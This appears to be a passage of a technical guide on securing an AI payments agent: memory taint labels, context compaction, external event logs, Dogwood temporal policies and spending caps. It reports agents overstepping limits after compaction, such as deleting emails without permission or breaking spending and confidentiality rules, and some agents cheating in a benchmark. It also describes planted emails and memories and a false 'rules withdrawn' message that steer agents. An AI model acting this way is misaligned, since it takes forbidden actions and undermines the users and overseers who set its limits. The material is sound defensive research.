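Some tainted memories turn out to be correct and useful, so a company needs a way to clear them. In PerMIT, a second model without tools searches the untrusted memories, and the main model receives only an opaque reference to the result. Before the agent can read the text or use it in a sensitive call, a confirmation screen shows the user the exact value, its source and the task. If the user accepts, PerMIT creates a new trusted copy for that one tool. The original stays untrusted, so the approval doesn't extend to the rest of the note.

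Jiang and colleagues prove that the user either typed each argument of a sensitive call or confirmed it for that tool, and the core of the proof is checked in Lean. The guarantee covers permission but not whether the value is true. If Ana confirms the false account number, it becomes trusted. The reviewer should compare the number with an independent source, for example by ringing a contact whose number was already in the supplier records.

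A PerMIT confirmation is also reusable and isn't tied to a task, a time or the call's other arguments, so an account number that Ana confirmed for Acme could later go into a payment to a different supplier. The company's approval rule needs a narrower confirmation that names the supplier and the field as well as the number. Confirming that a note is accurate also shouldn't remove its "confidential" label, because removing the label requires someone with the right to release the information.

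A language model can replace the user at the confirmation screen. When the agent's own model did this, Jiang and colleagues recorded no successful attacks in their main tests on four models, and the agents completed 83 to 93% of ordinary tasks. With the four-rule policy, the same models completed 25 to 67%, depending on the memory system. PerMIT also searches memories differently, which may explain part of the gap. The reviewing model wrongly rejected 9 to 14% of harmless requests, and two smaller reviewers rejected 8 to 32%. Nobody searched for attacks designed to fool these reviewers, so a person is still the safer choice for bank details.

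### Rules for changing and sharing memories

A summary should take the labels of everything the agent had read when it wrote the summary, including the memories it had retrieved. Shortening a text doesn't make it more trustworthy, so PerMIT keeps its summaries untrusted. If the company wants clean summaries, it can start a fresh session that reads only clean entries.

Merging needs more care because some systems do it automatically. Mem0 compares each new fact with the old ones, removes duplicates and resolves contradictions. If the false account number replaced the correct one, a label on the merged entry would stop the agent from using the false number, but the correct one would be gone. Merged entries should take the labels of all their sources, and a tainted session should be able to add entries but not overwrite or delete clean ones. Deletions are especially hard to trace later because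 a deleted entry leaves no label for the next session to inherit.

When Ana corrects a memory, the system should store her typed words as a new trusted entry and mark the old one as replaced. If the agent instead rewrites the entry by mixing her correction with the old text, the result keeps the old entry's label. Text that Ana pastes doesn't count as a typed correction, since she may have copied it from the email that caused the error. PerMIT treats pasted text as untrusted.

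Her correction also leaves earlier summaries of the false note unchanged, as would deleting the note. The system should keep the links between memories after a deletion, use them to find everything derived from the note, and withhold those entries until somebody has reviewed them. MemLineage supports this by adding a deletion marker to its log and keeping the original record, which is a hash, or short fingerprint, of the entry. The store could therefore remove the text itself where the law requires erasure. Entries derived from a tainted note should keep their taint labels for as long as they exist, even if the note is deleted or the company discards other event records sooner.

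When several agents or users share memory, the same rules must apply to every reader. If Ben's session retrieves a tainted note saved by Ana's, his session becomes tainted too. AgentKernel keeps memories private by default, requires explicit permission to share them, and never shares highly sensitive ones automatically. These restrictions limit how far taint from one bad email can spread and how many otherwise untainted sessions a tainted note can block.

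Shared memory also needs a rule for whose review counts. In PerMIT, Ana's confirmation clears a value only for her, but an entry becomes trusted for everyone once enough users have endorsed it for the same tool. Jiang and colleagues used a quorum of ten, with a panel to settle disputes. They calculate that a harmful entry would pass in at most 0.9% of attempts if each honest reviewer caught it 60% of the time and the attacker controlled two identities. The risk is higher if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, as ten copies of one agent are likely to. An accounts department may not have ten independent reviewers anyway, so for supplier records it makes more sense to accept confirmation only from the few people authorised to change them.

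## Storing enforcement history outside the model's context

A model can also lose history within a single session. It can use only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and a long job eventually fills it. Most agent harnesses then use compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a shorter summary, usually written by a language model. If the payments agent's rules and past actions exist only in its context, they survive only if the summary mentions them.

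Compaction can remove the text of a rule, such as the confidentiality rule, from the agent's context. It can also leave the rule in place but remove the record of what the agent did, such as opening the payroll file that morning. Either loss can lead to the same leak by email, but they need different remedies. Restoring the rule doesn't recover the record. If the rule is missing, a complete record helps only if something outside the model checks each action.

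A summary is a poor place to store rules or spending totals. Rules need exact wording, and "payments above $1,000 need approval" is much weaker once it becomes "get approval for large payments". A spending rule needs an exact total, but a summary may only record "paid several suppliers". Even if the total is correct, the enforcement point shouldn't accept it as evidence, because a model wrote it, perhaps after reading a planted email.

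Summaries lose working history as well as rules. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took long tasks that agents had completed, compacted the context partway through and asked twelve models to finish them. The models succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and the best, Claude Opus 5, reached 68.5%.

### Governance Decay: what happens when a rule drops out

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. Each episode starts with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Harmless work follows, the harness compacts the history, and the user then asks for something that would break the rule. The agent responds with one tool call, and a program checks whether the call has the forbidden effect. Five of the nine rules were company policies, such as a spending limit, and four were general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security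 number. Seven models faced each rule three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes.

With the full history in context, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the overall violation rate was 30%, with rates of 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 4% for Gemini-3.5-flash and zero for GLM-5.1. Models that had never seen the rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so compaction undid much of the rule's effect. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points for company policies but only 6 for safety norms, because models refuse many requests that violate those norms even without being given the rule. All three of the payments agent's rules are company policies.

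Another language model judged whether each compacted context still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it remained and in 38% of the 315 where it was missing. To check whether a long history was the cause, Chen gave GLM-5.1 a long context without compaction, and it never broke the rule. The model broke the rule in 60% of episodes when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen restored it to the same summary.

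Chen also had three models write summaries for one another, using the five company policies and 15 episodes per combination. The table gives the violation rates.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as agent | GLM-5.1 as agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

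GLM-5.1 did well in the main test because its summaries kept the rule, and it lost that advantage when another model wrote the summary. Chen concludes that the summariser causes the failure. The agent matters too, since Claude broke rules about a third as often as DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. A company that switches to a cheaper summariser should retest its agent even if the agent's own model stays the same.

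Cutting the summary from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of rules it kept from 88% to 23%. Repeated compaction raised the violation rate, which reached 78% after four rounds. An attacker who can place text in the agent's context can also make the summariser more likely to drop a rule.

Chen's remedy is to pin the rules. The harness keeps them in a separate buffer, restores them word for word after every compaction and checks that they are there. Pinning cut violations to zero for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens to the context. Agents with pinned rules also completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was part of the ordinary history. However, pinning does not guarantee that the model follows the rules. A false message in the recent context, saying that the operator had withdrawn them, raised violations to 17%, and marking the rules as impossible to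 override only reduced this to 10%.

### How the later measurements compare

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link between lost instructions and violations. A user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but to wait for approval before deleting any. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary had omitted the instruction to wait in 75 sessions, and 28 of those (37%) ended in a deletion, almost the same rate as Chen's 38%.

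The two studies differ on how much restoring the rule helps. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an old open model that may follow instructions less reliably. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the task to deleting promotional emails and spam, which conflicts with an instruction to wait.

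Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, compared summaries that kept the limits on an agent's authority with summaries that deliberately left them out. Five models broke the limits in 87 of 100 runs when the summaries omitted them and in none of 100 when the summaries kept them. The 87% comes from the four tasks with the most violations, and the rate across all ten tasks in that part of the study was 62%. The runs with omitted limits also came from an earlier experiment in the same paper. Still, the comparison supports Chen's finding that compaction is harmless if it preserves the rules.

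In a separate experiment, Ying and colleagues varied whether the environment offered a forbidden action. When the action was unavailable, there were no violations, even with the limits missing. When it was available, agents violated the limits in 9% of runs if the limits were intact and 55% if they were missing. Blocking the action therefore protects against both a model that has forgotten a rule and one that ignores a rule it can see.

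Estimates of how many rules survive summarisation vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 instructions into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, and the summarisers kept 17% of them on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions, in which the next summary kept 81% of the users' 269 constraints. The gap is likely due in part to the fact that many real constraints describe the product the user wants, which a summariser needs in order to continue the work. Summaries lost 6% of these constraints, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Wang and colleagues also mostly used smaller open models and placed the instruction at the start of a long conversation about other things.

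Rules like the company's are what summaries lose most, and the losses build up because each summary draws on the one before. In a benchmark where agents rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, the first summary dropped 0.9 rules on average and the tenth dropped 1.9, even though the summariser's prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7, so a better model can help a lot. Salle and colleagues found no sign that losing the rules caused cheating, since the agents that cheated began before the first compaction.

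### What a rule must still be when the agent acts

A rule can survive compaction and still fail. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) requires a rule to be present, sound and correctly bound when the model chooses an action. Suppose Ana tells the agent not to pay Acme's invoice 20 until she has confirmed it. The rule is absent if the summary omits it. It is unsound if it becomes "confirm Acme's invoices where appropriate", because that permits a payment Ana has forbidden. It is wrongly bound if it becomes "don't pay the invoice until Ana confirms it" and the agent takes this to mean invoice 21. Fixed identifiers for the supplier and invoice prevent this binding error.

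Santos-Grueiro also recommends a check before each call to the model. The harness works out which rules might apply and stops if they don't all fit in the space reserved for them. In 25 of 48 test cases with little space, a harness that pinned rules without this check called the model with some rules missing. With the check, the harness stopped in those 25 cases instead.

In 90 runs by Santos-Grueiro with five models, no agent proposed a forbidden action, although the rule was missing or damaged in 20 of them. This seems to contradict Chen's result, but Chen's users asked for the forbidden action, while the final requests in Santos-Grueiro's runs were neutral, such as asking the agent to finish the job. Santos-Grueiro's tool descriptions also hinted at the policy. A missing rule may therefore do little harm until a request pushes the agent towards breaking it. Santos-Grueiro advises checking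 the proposed action against the original rule, outside the model, whether or not the model still has its copy.

### An event log, a derived state and a check

For the company's rules, that outside check needs the history too. The enforcement point should write its own event log, adding entries but never changing or deleting them. From the log it computes its much smaller enforcement state, also called the derived state. If *q* is the state and *e* the next event, then

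*q*ₙ = *δ*(*q*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

where *δ* is ordinary code, like the transition function of the security automaton but with counters added. The same log always gives the same state. L3M, the agent runtime that Eisenach and colleagues built, works out an agent's next step from its log in this way, and only one process may write to that log.

*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which every action passes through a log before it runs. One component logs the intended action, others vote on it, another logs the decision, and a separate executor runs approved actions and logs the results. Each component may add only its own kinds of entry, so the executor, which runs code the model wrote, can't log an approval for itself.

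For the payments agent, the steps could be:

1. The agent proposes a payment. The enforcement point gives it an identifier and logs the proposal.
2. The enforcement point updates the derived state from the log and checks the payment against the rules.
3. If the payment passes, the enforcement point logs the decision together with a reservation, an amount that it sets aside from Ana's daily limit.
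4. It sends the payment to the bank with the identifier.
5. It logs the bank's answer, then confirms the reservation or returns the money to Ana's limit.

Steps 2 and 3 must form an indivisible operation, because otherwise two payments could pass the check against the same total. Compaction doesn't affect enforcement. If the model's summary leaves out the payroll file, Ana's state is still "exposed" and the enforcement point still blocks the email.

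The company should still keep the log, which it needs to correct mistakes and to migrate the state when rules change. The enforcement point can save a snapshot of the state with the number of the last log entry reflected in it. After a restart, it can load the snapshot and apply only later entries instead of rereading the whole log. Data protection law governs how long the company may keep the log.

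### LedgerAgent: structured state for the model and the gate

The model also works better when it can see the current state in a clear form. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system that copies the results of successful read calls into a ledger, where each record has a fixed address such as "orders.1234". Ordinary code does the copying and adds the ledger to the prompt before each model call. Before the agent changes anything, a gate checks the call against coded rules that use the ledger's data. The gate can allow the call, return it to the model with the reason, or block it. In one case, it blocked an agent from cancelling an airline booking because the ledger showed an uninsured economy ticket outside the 24-hour cancellation period.

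Uddin and colleagues ran each task four times in four areas of customer service. With LedgerAgent, the average success rate rose by 3.4 percentage points for Kimi-K2.5, 4.7 for GLM-5 and 7.3 for MiniMax M2.5. The share of tasks that succeeded in all four runs rose by 5.6 to 8.3 points. On airline and retail tasks, the average success rate rose by 12.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 15.5 for GPT-5.2.

Results were worse in the telecom test, where the success rate fell by 14 points for Kimi-K2.5, 4 for GLM-5 and 7 for MiniMax M2.5. Almost all the remaining failures were required actions that the agent never took, which a gate that only blocks calls can't fix. Users can also change the records in this test, so the ledger may have been out of date at times.

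LedgerAgent's ledger stores what the agent has read, not a history of what it did, and a write doesn't update the ledger until the agent reads the record again. If the payments agent sent two payments without rereading the account in between, a gate with only this ledger would check both against the same total. The spending rule therefore needs the enforcement point's log, although a ledger would still help the agent find the right invoice.

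### Resuming a session

The enforcement point is easier to restore than the agent. Balakrishnan and colleagues explain that replaying an agent's work depends on the agent making the same choices again, which a language model may not do. Restoring a saved copy of the agent also doesn't reverse payments it has already made. The enforcement point's derived state avoids these problems because ordinary code computes it from events that have already happened.

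After a crash, the company's system should take these steps before it accepts a tool call:

1. Cut off the old copy of the agent. A machine that seems to have failed may only have lost its connection, and it could come back and carry on paying.
2. Load the rules from their original source, not from a summary.
3. Restore the derived state from the latest snapshot and the log entries after it.
4. Settle every action that the log shows as allowed but without a result, by asking the bank or other outside service what happened.
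5. Give the model the rules, the current state and a list of any actions that remain unsettled.

After a compaction without a crash, only steps 2 and 5 are necessary, because the enforcement point never stopped. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) includes two of these ideas in a checklist for builders, namely logging side effects before they run and restoring rules from their source after a summary. Both passed automated tests, but only in Joshi's own harness.

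Step 4 matters because a framework can repeat finished work when it resumes. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tested CrewAI, a framework for building agents, by making a workflow fail after its first step had finished. When CrewAI resumed from a checkpoint, it ran the first step again. The final counter was still correct because the count had also restarted, so only a separate record of outside effects revealed the duplicate. If that step had been a payment, the company would have paid twice, and the framework's own state would have looked normal.

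*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes logging every model output and tool response, so that a resumed task can reuse them up to the point of failure. This avoids most repetition, but the log can't show whether an action took effect if its response never arrived. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) warns that detecting duplicates by comparing the contents of calls can block legitimate repeats, such as two equal instalments to the same supplier, and does nothing about an action that was wrong the first time. It also found that identifiers created by the model don't reliably prevent duplicates, so the enforcement point should create the identifiers instead.

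### A crash between "allowed" and "recorded"

Suppose Ana has spent $6,000 of her $10,000 limit and the agent proposes a payment of $3,000. A simple enforcement point allows it, sends it to the bank and adds it to the total once the bank replies. If the enforcement point crashes after the bank has paid but before recording the payment, its total is still $6,000 when it restarts. The agent, which has no record of success, tries again. The enforcement point allows the second payment because it calculates a new total of $9,000, which is under the limit, but the company has paid out $12,000 and paid the supplier twice.

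With a reservation, the enforcement point logs the $3,000 before it contacts the bank. After the restart, Ana's total is $9,000 including the reservation, so a second $3,000 payment would exceed the limit. The next step depends on when the crash happened.

| When the crash happens | What the log contains | What the bank has done | What to do after the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reservation | A proposal only | Nothing | Let the agent propose the payment again |
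| After the reservation, before sending | A reservation without a result | Nothing | Return the $3,000 to Ana's limit |
| After the bank pays, before recording | A reservation without a result | Paid $3,000 | Confirm the reservation |
| After recording | A confirmed payment | Paid $3,000 | Nothing |

The two middle rows look identical in the log, so the enforcement point has to query the bank using the payment's identifier. If the bank has no record of the payment, the request may still be on its way, and the enforcement point should cancel it or wait until it can no longer arrive before releasing the reservation. If the bank doesn't respond, the reservation stays. Ana can then spend only $1,000 more that day, which is inconvenient but keeps the company within its limit.

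A retry can also make the total too high. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found this fault in a draft protocol that adds a payment to the total before it returns its response. If the response is lost and the client retries, the protocol can count the same payment twice. The corrected version stores the request's key, cost and result in one indivisible step, so a retry finds the earlier result and adds nothing.

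The enforcement point should also mark an approval as used before the payment goes out. It should count events that loosen a rule, such as a refund that restores part of the limit, only after they are confirmed.

### Which state forked sessions should share

When a session forks, each branch needs its own conversation. Copying the enforcement state as well would multiply the limits, so the branches should share any state that describes the outside world, including spending totals, reservations, and used or withdrawn approvals.

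Taint labels can differ between branches. If Ana goes back to a point before the agent read an outside email, the new branch can start without the "untrusted" label, as long as files and memories written after that point carry their own labels. The "exposed" label still applies in both branches because the confidentiality rule groups events by user.

Rewinding a conversation needs the same separation. In L3M, rewinding removes everything after the chosen point from what the model sees, as a user would expect. But it doesn't reverse payments already made, so the enforcement point should log the rewind as a new event and keep every earlier payment in the total.

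## Setting how long past actions count

The enforcement point's log may keep every payment Ana has ever made, but last month's payments shouldn't count toward today's $10,000 limit. Each rule therefore needs a starting time, the *s*(*a*) in the definition of a history window.

### Time operators in Dogwood

AWS customers write history-dependent rules for AgentCore in Dogwood, an open-source policy language. Dogwood extends Cedar, an older language that evaluates each request separately. A `permit` rule allows an action, a `forbid` rule overrides any `permit`, and the gateway denies any action that no rule permits.

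A `temporal` block in a rule refers to earlier events. AWS's documentation lists three kinds. The gateway records a `request` when it authorises a call, a `response` when the tool succeeds, and an `error` when it denies the call or the tool fails. Dogwood has these operators:

- `formerly within 1h` *B* is true if *B* occurred in the past hour.
- *A* `since within 1h` *B* is true if *B* occurred in the past hour and *A* has held ever since.
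- `count` and `sum` give the number of matching events in a window, or the total of one of their fields.

The company's approval rule would look like this, where `request_approval` is a tool that shows a payment to an authorised person and returns the answer:

```
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Pay___send_payment", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 1000 }
unless temporal {
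    formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"Pay___request_approval"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.supplier: context.input.supplier,
        input.amount: context.input.amount,
        output.approved: true
    }
};
```

Fields that start with `context.input` belong to the proposed payment, and the others belong to the earlier approval. Requiring them to match stops an approval for Acme from covering a payment to someone else. A separate `permit` has to allow payments in general.

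The spending rule adds up amounts:

```
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Pay___send_payment", resource)
when temporal {
    exists (spent: Long).
        (sum paid for (paid: Long), (i: Timepoint).
            where (formerly within 24h (
                AgentCore::Action::"Pay___send_payment"::request{
                    eventResource: resource, input.amount: paid } && tp(i)))) == spent
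        && spent > 10000
};
```

The term `tp(i)` attaches each payment's position in the history to its amount. Without it, three payments of $4,000 would add up to $4,000, because the underlying logic uses sets, which hold each value only once.

### Metric first-order temporal logic

Dogwood's operators are shorthand for formulas in metric first-order temporal logic, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*. A temporal logic can express that one event came before another. "Metric" means the formulas can include time limits, and "first-order" means they can use variables, for example to require the same supplier in two events.

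Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008), in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*, define the operators over a sequence of positions *i* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, each with a timestamp *τ*ᵢ. For a window of length *d*:

- "Once *B*" holds at *i* if *B* holds at some position *j* ≤ *i* with *τ*ᵢ − *τ*ⱼ < *d*.
- "*A* since *B*" holds at *i* if such a *j* exists and *A* holds at every position after *j*, up to and including *i*.

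The "since" operator can make an approval valid for only one payment. The enforcement point allows a payment if no payment of that invoice has completed since the invoice was approved. The rule has to check for completed payments because position *i* is the current request. If it required that no payment had been *requested* since the approval, the current request would itself break the rule, and every payment would be blocked.

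*The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) uses a spending cap much like the company's as its main example. No user may withdraw more than $10,000 in 30 days. In the sample log, Alice breaks the rule by withdrawing $6,000 on day 10 and another $6,000 on day 30. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60, which is allowed because the withdrawals are 40 days apart. MonPoly has also checked policies against Google logs of more than 26 billion events, but it did so after the events had happened, with the logs split into slices and checked in parallel. This is easier than deciding whether to allow each action before it runs.

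InfoQ reports that Cedar's tools for formally analysing a set of policies don't work on temporal conditions, and that a long event log can slow down evaluation. A company should therefore keep rules that need no history in plain Cedar.

### What AgentCore's limits exclude

AWS allows a window of at most 24 hours, three temporal operators per policy and 25 temporal policies per policy engine. Because of the window limit, these policies can't enforce weekly or monthly caps, including MonPoly's 30-day example. They also can't enforce a three-day waiting period after a supplier changes bank details, or a ban on ever paying the same invoice twice.

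The spending rule above also only approximates the company's rule, because it covers a single session and counts back 24 hours instead of starting at midnight. Dogwood doesn't yet support windows tied to the clock or calendar, but they are on its roadmap. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* adds that the language has no day-of-week function or holiday calendar, so it can't express "no payments at weekends".

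The maximum can also end a prohibition too early. AWS gives the example of a healthcare agent that may make no external calls for the rest of a session once it has read patient data. But a busy session can outlast the longest window. If Ana's agent reads the payroll file at 09:00 on Monday and she keeps the session active, that action drops out of the window at 09:00 on Tuesday. The agent is then allowed to email a supplier with the payroll data still in its context. To prevent this, the company would have to store the "exposed" state in its own database.

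### Four ways of forgetting payments

A spending cap can discount old payments in several ways. Let *a*ᵢ be the amount of the payment made at time *t*ᵢ, and let *C* be the $10,000 cap.

A fixed window adds up payments since a set boundary, such as midnight, and then starts again from zero:

*F*(*t*) = sum of *a*ᵢ with midnight ≤ *t*ᵢ < *t*

A sliding window always covers the same length of time *L*, here 24 hours:

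*S*(*t*) = sum of *a*ᵢ with *t* − *L* ≤ *t*ᵢ < *t*

Under either scheme, a new payment *a* passes if it and the sum total at most *C*.

A token bucket holds an allowance *b*, which refills at a constant rate *r* up to a capacity *B*. If the last update was at *t*₀, then

*b*(*t*) = min(*B*, *b*(*t*₀) + *r*(*t* − *t*₀))

A payment passes if it is no larger than *b*, and the enforcement point subtracts it from the allowance. Over any period *T*, at most *B* + *rT* can pass.

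Under exponential decay, each payment's weight halves every *h* hours. The enforcement point keeps a score *x*, to which it adds each new payment, and between payments

*x*(*t*) = *x*(*t*₀) × 2^(−(*t* − *t*₀)/*h*)

A payment is allowed if adding it to the current score *x* gives at most *C*. Constant spending of *s* per hour adds *s* to the score each hour, while decay with a half-life of *h* hours removes *x* × ln 2 / *h* per hour. The score settles at *x* = *s* × *h* / ln 2, where these two rates are equal.

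Suppose the agent has paid nothing for weeks, then pays $10,000 for Ana at 23:50 on Monday. The bucket has a capacity of $10,000 and refills at $10,000 a day, or about $417 an hour. The score has a half-life of 16.64 hours, so it settles at $10,000 if the agent steadily spends $10,000 a day. The middle columns show how much more the agent could pay at each time if it had paid nothing since Monday's payment.

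| Scheme | 00:10 on Tuesday | 11:50 on Tuesday | Just after 23:50 on Tuesday | Most that can pass in any 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Sliding window | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Token bucket | $139 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Exponential decay | $138 | $3,935 | $6,321 | $20,000 |

The fixed window lets twice the cap through in 20 minutes. The token bucket and exponential decay can also allow $20,000 in 24 hours, but the second $10,000 can only go out gradually over the day, which gives somebody time to notice. A smaller bucket, with a capacity of $4,000 and a refill of $250 an hour, could strictly enforce the cap of $10,000 in any 24 hours, but it would block every single payment above $4,000.

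The sliding window is the best choice for the payments agent. It keeps each calendar day within $10,000, except on the 25-hour day when clocks go back. But if Ana uses up her limit at 17:00, she has to wait until 17:00 the next day. Token buckets are better suited to frequent actions such as database queries, where a short burst does little harm.

### What an enforcement point can safely forget

These schemes need different amounts of storage. A fixed window stores one total and a date, and a token bucket or a decaying score stores one number and the time of its last update. A sliding window stores the time and amount of every payment in it.

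*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) gives the general condition for replacing a history with a summary. Two histories with the same summary must still share a summary whenever the same event is added to both, and the verdict must depend only on the summary and the proposed action.

The state of an automaton meets this condition, so the confidentiality rule needs only "clean" or "exposed", however many files the agent has read. A lifetime total also meets it, since the new total is the old total plus the new payment, but a sliding-window total does not. Suppose Ana pays $6,000 at 09:00 and $2,000 at 15:00, while Ben pays $2,000 at 09:00 and $6,000 at 15:00. Both totals are $8,000 that evening. At 09:01 the next morning, Ana's is $2,000 and Ben's is $6,000, so a $5,000 payment should be allowed for Ana but not for Ben. An enforcement point that had stored only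 the $8,000 total couldn't distinguish the two cases.

Hourly totals are an approximation that needs less storage. If the enforcement point treats every payment as if it happened at the end of its hour, it needs to store about 25 numbers per user. It may block a payment for up to an hour too long, but it never allows one too early.

For a rule such as "approved within the past hour", Basin and colleagues' monitor stores each matching value with its age. At 14:05, Ana's 13:40 approval of $3,000 for Acme has an age of 25 minutes. At 14:40 the monitor discards it, because an approval that old can't affect any later verdict. Basin and colleagues prove that, if only a limited number of positions share a timestamp, the monitor's storage depends on how many different data values have appeared, not on how long it has been running.

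Dropping more than this changes which policies an enforcement point can enforce. Fong studies "shallow" histories, which keep the set of past events but not their order. These are enough for the confidentiality rule, which depends only on whether a confidential read has occurred, and for the Chinese Wall policy, which bars a consultant who has seen one company's files from opening a competitor's.

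A shallow history can't handle approvals that Ana can withdraw, because it doesn't record the order of events. "Approve, withdraw" and "withdraw, approve" contain the same two events, but only the second should permit a payment. A shallow history also can't count identical payments, for the same reason that Dogwood needs `tp(i)`. But Fong points out that if each event includes its position in the sequence, the set of events is enough to enforce any policy that the full history can.

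Deliberately erasing events from the set can restore some of the lost information about their order. If each withdrawal erases the earlier approval and each approval erases the earlier withdrawal, the set always shows which came last. But no such scheme works for every rule. With two possible events, there are four possible sets but eight sequences of length three, so at least two sequences must produce the same set, and some rule treats those two differently.

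### How long each kind of event should count

Approvals can expire quickly, because the agent only has to ask Ana again when one does. AWS's examples give an identity check 15 minutes and a supervisor's approval 30, though nobody has measured which durations work best. A timer alone is a crude test of whether an approval is still valid. Suppose Ana approves Acme's invoice at 13:40 and someone changes Acme's bank details at 13:50. A one-hour window still allows the payment at 14:00. A rule with `since` can end the approval when the bank details change, so the one-hour limit is needed only for changes that the rule doesn't mention.

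A timer can also remove permissions from an agent that nobody is watching. In AWS's private banking example, the agent should lose the ability to trade after 15 minutes without contact from an adviser. The example's code does the opposite, permitting trades only when no adviser has interacted in the past 15 minutes. A reviewer should test each time-limited rule before and after its deadline.

A confidentiality label should last as long as the agent can still use the data, whether from its context, its memory or a file. It shouldn't expire after a set time, because information such as salaries doesn't become less private overnight. Some information does stop being confidential, such as company results once they are published, and in those cases publication should end the label. If the company instead ends the "exposed" state at midnight, it should also discard the agent's context and make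 sure that notes and files have their own labels. Otherwise, Ana's agent can leak the payroll data just after midnight.

Untrusted-source labels are the hardest to set a time limit for. Labels that never expire can spread until they block almost every change to a supplier's details, and staff will then probably look for a way around the rule. With a 24-hour expiry, the agent would at least regain its permissions after a day without outside mail. An old email also becomes less likely to influence the agent as other material replaces it in the context.

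However, an attacker can choose when planted text takes effect. If the label lasts 24 hours, the attacker can plant an instruction to change Acme's account number in two days, and a note in persistent memory can take effect much later. For this reason, the low-water-mark policy, an older security model that Fong describes, has no expiry. A program's integrity level falls to that of the least trusted data it has read and never rises again.

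Expiry is harder to justify where the damage would be serious, as with bank details. An agent can safely regain its permissions by starting a new session with nothing untrusted in it, or by having a person review the data. Unlike a timer, both remove the source of the risk. A company might reasonably accept expiry for minor actions, such as adding a reminder to Ana's calendar.

Spending is different because a daily cap limits the rate of loss, so old payments should stop counting. The length of the window should depend on how quickly someone would notice a problem. If the company reviews payments once a week, an agent under an attacker's control could pay out $70,000 on Ana's behalf before anyone looked, without exceeding her daily cap. A second cap of, say, $20,000 over seven days would limit that loss. The ban on paying an invoice twice needs a much longer window, because a supplier may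 send the same invoice again months later.

### Mistakes that shift the count

Designers often count the current request wrongly. Dogwood includes it in any condition about the same action, so a rule allowing "no more than three" should block when the count exceeds three, not when it reaches three. Adding the proposed amount to Dogwood's sum would count it twice, so a $6,000 payment would count as $12,000 and never pass. A rule requiring a one-minute pause between payments has to match completed payments, because matching requests would always find the current one and block every payment.

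It is less clear whether denied attempts count, because AWS's accounts conflict. AWS says in its documentation that the gateway records a denied call as an `error`, which a sum of `request` events would leave out, but says in its post on writing policies that denied attempts count towards such limits. If Ana has spent $7,000 and the agent is denied a $4,000 payment, counting that attempt would raise her total to $11,000, and even a $100 payment would then fail. Each denied retry would raise the total further. A company can find out which account is correct by sending a payment that exceeds the cap and then a small one.

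It is better to leave denied payments out of the spending total and watch for them with a separate rule. AWS shows a rule that blocks transfers for three minutes after the gateway denies a balance lookup. Tool failures are also `error` events, so an ordinary network fault could trigger the same block.

Concurrent calls can defeat a cap that counts only completed payments. In an example from AWS that InfoQ describes, three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any has finished. A $5,000 cap on completed transfers allows all three, while the same cap on requested transfers blocks the third. Single-use approvals in Dogwood have the same weakness unless the enforcement point marks each one as used before its payment goes out. AWS's limits on model usage also allow some overuse, because the gateway records the actual number of tokens only after the model responds.

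Clocks that disagree cause smaller errors. Suppose the server that records approvals is accurate but the one that checks payments is five minutes slow. The slow server records a 14:43 payment as happening at 14:38, so an expired approval from 13:40 still appears valid. Turnkey, which provides infrastructure for digital wallets, avoids inconsistencies within a request by using a single trusted server time for all of the request's checks. An enforcement point that runs on several servers also needs one agreed source of time for its events.

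Events also need a sequence number, because an imprecise clock may give an approval and its withdrawal the same timestamp. A rule that resets at midnight needs a specified time zone. For a company in New York, midnight in UTC falls at 19:00 or 20:00, so a cap that resets then would let an agent use its full limit in the afternoon and again that evening.

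## Limiting the total of many agents

The spending rule lets the agent pay out $10,000 a day for each member of staff. If forty people use the payments agent, together they can spend $400,000 a day, which may be far more than the company is willing to lose. On most days, few people come near their limit. But if everyone receives the same forged notice of overdue invoices, forty copies of the agent could each pay out $10,000 within an hour, and every payment would pass its own check. The company therefore needs a second cumulative limit, on the total across all staff, and the enforcement point has to check it before each payment.

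### A simulated fleet of fifty purchasing agents

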